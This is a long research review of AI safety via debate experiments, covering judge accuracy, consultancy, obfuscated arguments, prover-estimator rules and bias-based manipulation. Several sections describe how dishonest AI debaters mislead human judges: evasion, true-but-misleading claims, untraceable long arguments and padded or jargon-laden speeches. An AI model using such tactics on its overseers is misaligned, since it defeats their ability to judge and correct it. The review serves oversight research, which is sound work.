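People who judge debates about an unfamiliar story start with no opinion about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by contrast, chose a subject on which people already disagreed. From a pool of 650 candidates they recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, and the study used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles.

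People can hold the right general belief and still misjudge such claims. For example, someone who is sure that masks work may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and were given relevant sources to cite. Judges could ask questions over three rounds. They also answered before each session, so the study measured accuracy without help using the same people and the same claims. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

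Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's lead at the end was therefore 10 points, with an interval from about 4 to 16 if the sessions were independent, and a wider one in practice because each judge did several. (The researchers also tried claims about the climate, but with AI systems as the judges.)

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 among sceptical ones, where the lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The leads differed because consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 points among mainstream judges and raised it by 5 among sceptical ones.

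The counts that Rahman and colleagues published can be split between honest and dishonest consultants. The table gives the share of right answers before and after each kind of session.

| | Honest consultant | Dishonest consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 63% → 86% | 64% → 29% | 64% → 71% |
| Sceptical judges | 61% → 82% | 58% → 47% | 62% → 69% |
| All judges | 62% → 84% | 61% → 37% | 63% → 70% |

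An honest consultant raised judges' accuracy 22 points above their unaided level, and a dishonest one lowered it by 24 points, to 37%. These judges moved towards whatever the consultant told them, whether or not it was true. In the story experiment with human consultants, judges were still right about 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest, so an opponent had many more errors to prevent here.

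Mainstream judges were especially easy to mislead. Perhaps people who accept the scientific consensus are also quicker to believe an adviser who cites scientific articles, but the experiment didn't test this. Rahman and colleagues did test whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs and got p = 0.13, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

### Code that the judges couldn't read

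The New York University group moved from stories to code. The judges had never programmed, so the AI debaters' advantage was their understanding of code. The judges decided which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, and could search the web as they did so.

Each of the two pilots had five judges, four questions, ten debates and ten consultancies. All the judges had already worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

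One piece of code in the first pilot counted the even and odd numbers below 12 that read the same backwards. The right answer was 4 and 6, and the wrong one was 10 and 2. The AI system defending the wrong answer claimed that even numbers were more likely to read the same backwards, then contradicted this and admitted that its answer was implausible. Another piece of code counted the sentences that began with the word "I" in the text "Hello world". A consultant who had to defend the answer 1 said that the code should be understood metaphorically. At least one judge worked through the calculation without needing the debaters.

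For the second pilot, the group chose harder questions and switched to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The model refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers removed all such hints. They also gave the debaters a step-by-step record of what the code did, with a doctored version for the dishonest side. The debaters still made obvious mistakes, and now the honest ones did too, while one consultant insisted that 14 was less than 5.

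The pilots disappointed the group because judges did well in consultancy. An opponent can only be useful if a lone expert can mislead the judge, and these experts mostly couldn't. The researchers concluded that their experiment was a poor test of debate rather than evidence against it. The pilots were also too small to show much. Even if judges had been right in all ten debates of a pilot, the 95% interval for their accuracy would have started at 72%.

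### Scientific topics, with no hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a larger attempt to test debate without hidden texts. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable Anthropic model, played the debaters and consultants. It had no special source to quote, so its only advantage over the judge was knowing more.

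One pair of statements was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for research into such flights and later gave up because they weren't viable. The dishonest debater also had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In one debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater, who hadn't yet seen that speech, argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

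The researchers recruited judges online and first asked each a general question, such as whether humans have built supersonic aircraft. They used the answers to make sure roughly half of the debate judges started with a wrong general belief. Each judge then chose between the two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. The judges weren't allowed to look anything up.

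Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% among the 80 who heard a consultant.

| | Right before | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 judges) | 38 | 19 | 4 | 53 |
| Consultancy (80 judges) | 41 | 16 | 18 | 39 |

The test for an improvement depends only on the judges who changed their minds. In debates, 23 judges did so, and 19 of them moved to the right answer. If each change had been equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen about 0.3% of the time. After correcting for the study's many comparisons, the researchers report p = 0.028.

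The debates pushed judges towards the right answer, and random switching explains only a small part of the gain. A group that starts below 50% can improve by switching at random, because more of its members are wrong than right. But if judges with right and wrong answers had been equally likely to switch, the 23 changes would have added about 4 right answers instead of the 15 they did add.

The debates corrected many wrong beliefs, but these judges started with such low accuracy that the correction may only have brought them up to the level of guessing. They gave 53 right answers out of 92, and the 95% interval, 47.5% to 67.7%, includes 50%. Of the 45 judges who began with the wrong general belief, 25 still chose the false statement after reading the debate.

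In other parts of the study, another 232 people read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Their published percentages fit 119 right answers before the debate and 137 after it. Adding them to the first group gives 190 right answers out of 324, or 58.6%, with an interval from about 53% to 64%. So people who read these debates probably do better than chance, by about 9 points. But the average gain over unaided accuracy shrinks from 16 points to 10.

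The comparison with consultancy is less clear. Judges were right 57.6% of the time after debates and 48.75% after consultancies, a difference of 9 points with a margin of error of 15. Including all 324 debate judges gives a difference of 10 points with a margin of 12, so the range still includes zero. The changes in accuracy favour debate more strongly. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points in the first debate group and fell by 2.5 in consultancy, and the interval for that 19-point difference runs from about 2 to 36. But the debate judges had started 10 points lower, so they had more mistakes to correct. They started lower mostly because the people with wrong general beliefs in that group happened to do much worse on the specific statements (20% right, compared with 37.5% in the consultancy group).

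Debates could also be longer than consultancies. Debaters and consultants had the same limit of 100 words per speech, but a debate could contain 600 words and a consultancy only 300, plus whatever the judge asked. Some of debate's advantage here may come from the additional reading, an imbalance the story experiments had avoided.

The researchers also tested whether reading a debate helps people answer a related question. They had 89 people read a debate and then choose between two statements about a different aspect of the same topic. Someone who had read about the supersonic ban, for instance, might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, about the same as for people who answered the question they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the interval runs from 49% to 67%, so these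 judges may have done no better than guessing.

### Why 88% in one study and 58% in another

The three completed experiments gave very different levels of accuracy:

| | Stories | COVID-19 claims | Scientific topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 21, trained | 68, several sessions each | 172, one session each |
| Evidence | quotations that software had checked | citations of articles | the debaters' word |
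| Unaided | 60% | 61–63% | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) |
| After debate | 88% | 70% | 58% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 60% | 49% |

Accuracy after debate differs by 30 points, but debate beats consultancy by 9 or 10 points every time, as it did when the debaters were people. Irving and Askell expected a ranking of methods to hold up better than any absolute score, and so far it has. The leads are this similar partly by luck, since each could be off by 5 points or more.

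The most important difference between the tasks is probably whether the judge has evidence they can trust. In the story debates, the judge could at least rely on the quotations. But a judge who has never heard of Concorde has no way to check when one debater says that it carried passengers and the other denies that such aircraft worked. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. When they took the quotations away from an AI judge, its accuracy fell.

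The judges' beliefs matter too. Readers of a debate about a story have little reason to favour either answer, while the science study deliberately included many people who started out wrong. Judges in that study who held the correct general belief were right 70% of the time after a debate, which matches the COVID-19 result but is still far below 88%.

Khan and colleagues also had unusually good judges, whom they had selected and trained. Each gave about 45 verdicts in the main test alone, whereas the judges of the scientific topics saw a single debate, with no practice.

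Weak debaters can't explain the lower score on the scientific topics. Claude Opus 4.5, which debated those topics, is far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, so the judges there should have done best if the debaters' ability decided the result. But Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, so it may also have defended false statements better.

Finally, the answer keys differ in quality. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every earlier reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer. The researchers in the science study wrote their own statements and didn't have specialists check them, so the highest accuracy a judge could reach is unknown. The statement about supersonic flight that they labelled false is partly true, because the American government paid for work on a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the funding in 1971. A well-informed judge could reasonably have hesitated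 over that pair.

The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes to the 30-point gap. Giving the science debaters articles to quote from, with software to check the quotations, would show how much of the gap comes from evidence the judge can trust.

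## When one debater is trying to mislead

In the debates described so far, one speaker had to defend the wrong answer, which need not involve deception. A barrister whose client turns out to be guilty may have quoted the evidence accurately and argued fairly. Other speakers hide or distort evidence, as the consultant did when he left out Pashkov's stolen car. A speaker can also exploit the judge's habits of thought without misrepresenting the evidence, for example by using technical words to make a weak point sound expert.

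Most experiments controlled only which debater had to defend the wrong answer. Debaters could hide evidence, and some did, but the researchers didn't vary how hard debaters tried to deceive the judge. In the story debates, software also exposed any invented quotation. The accuracy figures of 84% and 88% therefore measure how well judges do when one debater is assigned the wrong answer, and judges may do worse against a practised deceiver.

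Judges can't rely on spotting the liar. A 2006 review of lie-detection experiments by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo is usually quoted as finding that people were right 54% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. In the story experiment, lone dishonest experts fooled judges 40% of the time. Judges of a debate have more to go on than the speaker's word, because an opponent can supply what a liar leaves out, so a debater who sets out to deceive has to make that opponent useless.

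### Evasion in the physics debates

A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for ways a dishonest debater could mislead the judge. People played every part. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what went wrong.

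They had planned to compare debate with judges' unaided answers and with a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, an early form of consultancy. They dropped these comparisons when debates failed to work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Their new target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They then looked for failures and tried to fix them one by one, so their account explains how debates fail better than it shows how often they do.

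Dishonest debaters often avoided the question. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice's density were uneven. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question of his own. After a few such exchanges, judges found it hard to remember which objections still needed an answer.

Debaters also misled judges with claims that were individually true. In an invented example about the ice cube, a speaker says that the bubble takes up room, that melting lets the air escape, and that the water left behind takes up less room than the cube did. All three statements are true, so an opponent who checks them one at a time won't find an error, but together they suggest that the water level must fall. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and then melts into exactly that much water.

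Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking a misleading account than when they presented their own. This is a reason to be careful with the earlier calculation that a critic with no case of his own helped the judge as much as a full debater. That critic only had to discredit quotations, and he would struggle against a set of true statements that add up to a false impression.

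The team's first remedy was to make debaters divide their arguments into short claims and argue about one claim at a time. But a debater had only 250 characters for a whole argument, so his wording was often ambiguous, and he could later insist that he had meant whatever suited him. The team therefore allowed cross-examination of a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and had to explain what it meant. If the teammate's explanation conflicted with the debater's, the opponent could show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues thought this helped in practice.

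### An error that nobody can find

None of these rules solved the problem that Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) and called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often produce an argument so long that both sides know it contains a mistake but neither can say where.

Suppose a dishonest debater supports his answer with 1,024 steps. Every step has to be true for the answer to follow, and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows the answer is wrong, so she knows there is a false step, but she can't find it. The judge has time to check one step.

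In the earlier debate about counting primes, the opponent always knew which half of the range contained the error. Here the honest debater has to guess at each of ten halvings, so she reaches the false step in only one of 1,024 debates. In the rest, the judge checks a true step and the dishonest debater seems to have been right. Checking more steps doesn't help much, since a judge who checks 100 at random finds the error only about 10% of the time and would have to check 512 for an even chance.

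The honest debater can tell the judge that a flawed argument must have an error somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about a sound one. In both cases, the judge hears one debater say that every step is true and the other say that one step is false but he can't tell which. The step she checks will almost certainly be true whether the argument is sound or flawed.

The judge also can't take the opponent's silence as a sign that an argument is sound. She could in Kovařík and Carey's model, because the opponent there would easily have found a false statement. With an obfuscated argument, she needs to know whether the opponent could have found an error if there was one, and Barnes and Christiano point out that the honest debater may be unable to convince her either way.

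They use RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long, as an example. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. A debater who wants to deny that these factors exist claims that there are none below a certain size and none above it. One of the claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to make progress on a problem that no known method can solve in practice.

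Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that testing a number is easy and factoring it is hard. The judge then wouldn't expect anyone to find the flaw in the false argument. The physics arguments had no similar sign that a flaw would be hard to find. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an untraceable argument for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were also long. In two that they diagrammed, about 30 claims covered less than half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

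This shows that such arguments exist in ordinary language, but not how often a determined debater could find one. The researchers wrote the arguments and judged for themselves that the flaws were hard to find. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, they said they hadn't done so systematically.

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments at the start, so that each could quote any unsupported passage in the other's. The reply was that this works if the arguments are short enough to write down. Most arguments about a story are short enough. A debater who has read twenty pages can search them for a contrary line, which is probably why this problem doesn't appear in Michael and colleagues' list of errors. The problem is a greater threat when the debaters' advantage comes from years of training.

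### Letting the opponent be unsure

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed rules under which the honest debater no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides an argument into claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that claim into smaller ones. The prover scores only when right about the direction of the estimator's mistake, and the rewards grow as the debate approaches something the judge can check.

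Take the argument with 1,024 steps again. The estimator says that the conclusion is false and that each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent with each other. To score, the prover has to find a step whose estimate is clearly wrong, but he doesn't know where the error is either. He will almost certainly pick a true step, where the estimate is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and gain almost nothing. Under the old rules, the fact that nobody could find the error helped the person who had hidden it. Now it hurts him. (In the actual proof, the prover offers only a few claims at a time, because the estimator's work grows very quickly with their number.)

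An honest prover can be sure of winning only under two conditions. He must know the right answer to every claim that could come up in the debate. His argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the individual claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most

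*ρ* × ε

for some fairly small number *ρ*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. They calculate that *ρ* is 4 if two thirds of the studies support it, because a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. For a chain of 1,024 steps that all have to be true, *ρ* is 1,024. A doubt of one tenth of a percent about each step could then be enough to undermine the conclusion completely.

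The new rules stop a dishonest debater from winning with a long, fragile argument, but they also stop an honest debater from doing so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because the rules can't separate true arguments of this kind from false ones, and it seems safer to reject both. The drawback may be serious, since the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano described were long, and a mistake in any one of many claims could have ruined them.

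The result is also a mathematical proof that assumes the judge makes no mistake about the small claim at the end. Its guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions. Three researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and joined the paper as authors. Human debaters might find the rules difficult, because the estimator has to give consistent probabilities for many related claims.

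### The same evidence in different words

A debater who can't hide the evidence may still influence how the judge reacts to it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four short detective stories. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. The judges never saw the stories. They read three speeches from each side and said which side was accusing the culprit.

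The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four techniques: adding unnecessary length, using technical-sounding language, reasoning faultily, or repeatedly returning to the facts stated at the start. The rewritten speeches belonged to the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate, with 297 reading a manipulated debate and 72 an unmanipulated one.

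Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the manipulation, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant, since only about 75 people saw each technique. The experiment is good evidence that presentation can change verdicts, but it was too small to show reliably which kind of presentation matters most.

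The techniques worked for both sides, so they didn't make judges less accurate overall. Judges were right about 51% of the time in both the manipulated and the unmanipulated debates. Based on the published figures, accuracy was roughly 60% when the honest side used a technique and 43% when the dishonest side did.

The average effect of 8.6 points may combine different effects for the two speakers. Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when he used a technique and 50% of the time when his opponent did, and 8.6 is half of that gap. But judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time in unmanipulated debates, so the techniques seem to have helped the second speaker by about 21 points and the first speaker not at all. Each comparison with the unmanipulated debates has a margin of error of about 13 points, because so few people judged one.

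The researchers also selected the manipulated debates for their effect. They showed each one to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. An average attempt at manipulation would probably have affected people less. But a real deceiver could also write several drafts and keep the best, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did.

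A more important limitation is that the other side's speeches stayed the same. They responded to a fixed outline of the argument without reacting to its wording, so the opponent could never say that a speech was padded or that its reasoning was faulty. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judges even when an opponent has the chance to respond, but their experiment measured how a manipulative speech affects a judge when nobody objects to the manipulation. An alert opponent might have reduced the effect.

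Without such help, few judges noticed the manipulation. Afterwards, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported a biased argument, but so did 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% could say which side had been manipulated. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the rest chose it 63% of the time. Yet they identified the culprit no more reliably, at 52% compared with 51%, because distrusting a manipulative speaker is a mistake when he is accusing the right person. Judges who were familiar with the technique were no less vulnerable to it, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

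Accuracy was low in the unmanipulated debates, where only 37 of the 72 judges were right (an interval from about 40% to 63%). The researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom most readers of the story wrongly suspected, so unaided judges might have scored below 50%. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped. Accuracy may also have been low because the judges couldn't question the debaters or ask for another round, and had only a short practice debate to prepare them.

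### Who speaks first

Judges in the same experiment were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the unmanipulated debates, where 75% of the 32 judges who heard the honest side first were right, compared with 32% of the 40 who heard it second.

The apparent advantage of speaking first is very large, but it may come from differences between the stories, because the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The honest side always spoke first in debates about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and always second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. If the second pair of stories was harder, judges would have done worse on it whoever spoke first.

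On the unmanipulated debates, the AI judges gave 8 right verdicts out of 12 for the briefcase and trophy stories, but only 5 out of 12 for the other two. If people found the same stories hard, the order of speaking must have made a difference to them. But people and AI systems may well find different stories hard, and four stories are too few to tell.

Kovařík and Carey's check, running the same debate in both orders, would settle whether this result is genuine. In their model, the last speaker has the advantage, but if the result is genuine, an early impression mattered more to these judges than an unanswered reply. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem of speaking order by using simultaneous speeches.

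### Checking an answer one expects to be right

A judge can also be misled when nobody intends it, because she expects the expert to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with 192 people and an AI system that they accurately described as usually, but not always, correct. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. The AI system answered three of the four correctly.

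People first answered alone, then questioned the AI system and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by accepting the AI system's answer every time, so their attempts to check it lost them more right answers than they gained. When the AI system's original answer was wrong, they still ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases (38%). In 20 of those 72, the AI system had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

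Half the participants read the AI system's arguments for both answers before asking it any questions, which amounts to a debate with one speech on each side. This made them more cautious. Questioning the AI system multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about three, compared with about five for the other participants. They were also more accurate than the others when the AI system was wrong. Across all questions they scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The probabilities they gave were slightly further from the truth on average.

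These results fit the earlier arithmetic about critics and committees. When the expert is right 75% of the time, a more cautious judge has three times as many chances to doubt a right answer as to catch a wrong one.

Doing more research doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people check an AI system's longer answers online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

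### When one debater is more skilled

Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate doesn't show what happens when only the dishonest debater improves.

A simple odds model gives a rough idea. If judges are right 84% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, the odds in favour of the right answer are 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. Suppose that a more skilled dishonest debater divides those odds by some number *k*, his advantage. If *O* stands for the original odds, then

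accuracy = *O* / (*O* + *k*)

The misleading debater needs an advantage of 5.25 to bring the judge's accuracy down to 50%. In debates about scientific topics, where judges were right 57.6% of the time, the odds of a correct judgment were only 1.36 to 1, so an advantage of about 1.4 would be enough. On the Elo scale, which uses the same model, these advantages are about 290 and just over 50 points.

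Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests how large a realistic advantage might be. In their analysis, manipulation multiplied a judge's odds of choosing a given side by 1.44 (interval 1.14 to 1.83). The table applies that figure and two larger ones to earlier experiments.

| Debates | Equal skill | 1.44-fold advantage | Twofold advantage | Fivefold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters | 84% | 78% | 72% | 51% |
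| COVID-19 claims | 70% | 62% | 54% | 32% |
| Scientific topics | 58% | 49% | 40% | 21% |

If the model is right, the kind of manipulation that Liu and colleagues tested would lower judges' accuracy by about 6 points in the story debates and eliminate their whole advantage over guessing in the debates on scientific topics. A procedure that beats chance by only a few points offers little protection against a debater who is slightly better than his opponent.

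The model assumes that every question is equally difficult, which is certainly false. If instead the honest debater had an unanswerable quotation on 68% of the story questions, and equally skilled debaters each won half of the rest, judges would still be right 84% of the time with equal debaters. A dishonest debater with an advantage of 5.25 would win 84% of the remaining questions but none of those with an unanswerable quotation, so accuracy would fall only to 73%. How much unequal skill lowers accuracy therefore depends on how many questions the evidence settles outright, which can't be determined from the average accuracy.

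Some people and AI systems are much more persuasive than others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, that compared how well AI systems and people persuaded others. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, who included world championship debaters, even when the experts chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a children's charity.

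The experts were trying to persuade someone who heard only one side, and the experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up with the right answer. The experiments don't provide a value of *k* for a debate between a dishonest AI system and an honest person. But they do suggest that much of the AI systems' advantage came from supplying more information more quickly, since coached human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. The story debates already gave both sides the same amount of space. If a person argues against an AI system in front of a judge, equal limits on length and time should remove part of the mismatch, though not any advantage in knowledge.

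## How dependable the gain is across judges and questions

Judges of human debates are right 84% of the time on average. That figure doesn't show whether they are all about equally good or a few excellent judges are making up for many poor ones. It also doesn't show whether a judge can tell her correct verdicts from her mistaken ones, or whether she would do as well on a question about medicine as on one about a short story. Anyone who wants to rely on debate needs to know these things, because they will be using particular judges on particular questions.

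### Good judges and lucky ones

In the 2023 story experiment by Michael and colleagues, the top half of the judges were right in at least 90% of the human debates they heard. The top two were right in all 36 of theirs.

It sounds as if anyone could reach 90% by using only good judges. But the researchers identified the top half by looking at the results, and some judges reach the top of such a list by luck. Suppose 15 judges hear ten debates each, which is about the total in the experiment, and every judge has exactly an 84% chance of being right each time. The chance that a given judge gets at least nine right is

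0.84¹⁰ + 10 × 0.84⁹ × 0.16 = 51%

About half the judges would reach 90% even if all were equally skilled, so the top half's record isn't evidence that they were better than the rest.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the two perfect records. If each of the two heard 18 debates, a judge who is right 84% of the time would get all 18 right about 4% of the time, and two such judges named in advance would both do it about once in 500 tries. But nobody named these two in advance, and many other pairs of judges in the experiment might have done it. The two were probably better than average, but they might not stay perfect. Even for a judge chosen beforehand, 36 right verdicts out of 36 would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 90% to 100%, by Wilson's formula.

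Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to try to separate skill from luck. It describes each judge by the logarithm of her odds of being right. For human debates, the typical value is 1.8, or odds of about 6 to 1, and the variance between judges is 0.2. This means the typical judge is right 86% of the time and about two thirds of judges fall between 79% and 90%, so the differences between judges are real but modest.

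If the same model's estimates are right, roughly nine judges in ten are more accurate with debate than with human consultancy. The typical judge's value is 0.7 lower in consultancy, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75%, and the size of the fall varies between judges with a variance of 0.3. However, these estimates come from at most 19 people, and the 0.7 is only just statistically significant. If the true fall were close to zero, close to half of judges would benefit from debate.

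Judges' accuracy varied most when they questioned GPT-4 alone. Under the statistical model, two thirds of judges in that setting would score between 52% and 97%, perhaps because some had learned to catch GPT-4's clumsy lies and others hadn't. Adding an opposing debater may therefore make the result depend less on who is judging, which would be useful even where the average gain is small.

To test selected judges fairly, researchers have to choose them on one set of debates and measure them on another. Khan and colleagues did this, selecting their judges before the main test, but that test included no unselected judges, so it can't show how much selection helped.

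A judge's starting beliefs may matter more than her skill. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the study of scientific topics, people who began with the wrong general belief gained 24 points from a debate they judged alone, compared with 9 for those who began with the right one. The first group had more room to improve, but in every version of the experiment they were still right no more than 48% of the time at the end. Their verdicts were therefore the least reliable, even though they gained the most from debate.

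### Whether a confident verdict is a safer one

A judge who makes mistakes can still be useful if she knows when she is likely to be wrong. A judge is calibrated if her confidence matches her accuracy, so that she is right 70% of the time when she reports 70% confidence. Michael and colleagues sorted final verdicts into confidence bands ten points wide, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. The average gap was 11 points after human debates and 17 after human consultancies.

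Throughout a session, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies when they gave probabilities below 90%. When they gave probabilities above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition.

This last error is the most serious in practice, because people would be most willing to act on these verdicts. When judges of human debates reported at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time. Faulty answer keys explain some of this gap, since they limit accuracy to an estimated 92.5%, but judges knew that the keys contained mistakes and could have allowed for them.

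Keeping only these very confident verdicts would have raised accuracy slightly, from 84% to 88%. Judges in this experiment decided when to stop, and presumably many went on until they felt sure. If most verdicts are confident, confidence doesn't help much in telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

Filtering by confidence worked better on the scientific topics, where everyone read three rounds of debate and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Accuracy was 61.3% across a pool of people who had judged a debate alone or were about to discuss it with others. The 27.6% of the pool who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75.0% of the time. These percentages fit 45 correct verdicts out of 60, which gives an interval of about 64% to 86% for their accuracy. The remaining verdicts were right about 56% of the time.

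Someone with 100 such questions could therefore settle about 28 of them, get 21 right, and pass the other 72 to someone else, if anyone else is available. The filter is also not evidence that debate made these judges reliable, since some of the most confident may have known the answer before they read anything.

Confidence can also rise when accuracy doesn't. On the same topics, people who questioned a lone consultant saw their average confidence rise from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. People who read a debate went from 58 to 68 and became more accurate. A judge's increased confidence after hearing an expert is therefore weak evidence that the expert was right. Judges can still be confidently wrong after a debate, as some were in Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

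### Three judges instead of one

Courts often use several judges or a jury, and simple arithmetic suggests that debate should too. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, all three are right with probability *p*³, and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

People who judged a scientific debate alone were right 57.6% of the time, and the formula gives 61% for a majority vote of three such judges, if they are independent. For judges of human debates about stories, accuracy rises from 84% to 93%. Adding more judges raises accuracy further, though slowly when each is only a little better than chance. Reaching 90% would take about 70 independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time.

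This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It also implies that when judges are each right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. The judges of scientific debates were right 41.3% of the time before the debates, and a majority of three such judges would be right only 37% of the time.

The formula also assumes that judges' mistakes are independent, which can't be quite true if they read the same transcript. If the honest debater never mentions the decisive line, none of the judges will know about it. As an invented example, suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on the 80% of debates that are clear, but only 40% of the time on the 20% that are misleading. A single judge is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of three is right 86% of the time instead of the 93% the formula predicts. A very large jury would get nearly every clear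 debate right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it would be right about 80% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

Holding several debates on the same question might avoid part of this problem, since a different debater could find the line that the first one missed. The story experiment gives a little evidence for this. Verdicts from different human debates on the same question varied about as much as verdicts on different questions, so one wrong verdict didn't make another on that question noticeably more likely. But most questions had only one debate, and some mistakes would recur across debates anyway. More debates also can't correct a faulty answer key, and the 93% from the formula is slightly above the estimated ceiling of 92.5%.

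### Voting and talking it over

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides the only measured results for several human judges of the same debate. After the experiments, the researchers put 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

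Most of the difference between this 19-point gain and the smaller gains for single judges comes from majority voting, which magnifies changes near 50%. In these groups, 19.9% of individuals changed from a wrong answer to the right one and 6.9% changed the other way, a gain of 13 points. By the formula, if three independent judges each improved from 45% to 58% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority would rise from about 43% to 62%, almost exactly what happened. The voting result is therefore consistent with independent judges, but with only 72 groups, the margin of error on 62.5% is 11 points, so this comparison could miss a good deal of dependence.

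Groups of three judges voting together were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 58.6% for individuals after a debate in the same three experiments. That advantage of about 4 points is far too small to detect here. The 57.6% figure for people who judged alone is the wrong baseline for measuring the benefit of voting, because it doesn't cover the same set of experiments. Weighting votes by confidence made two more of the 72 groups correct, which could easily be luck.

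Voting helped some groups much more than others. After the debate, the majority was right 83% of the time in groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but 42% of the time where most had started with the wrong one. Jurors who share a misconception will probably reach the same verdict, however many of them there are.

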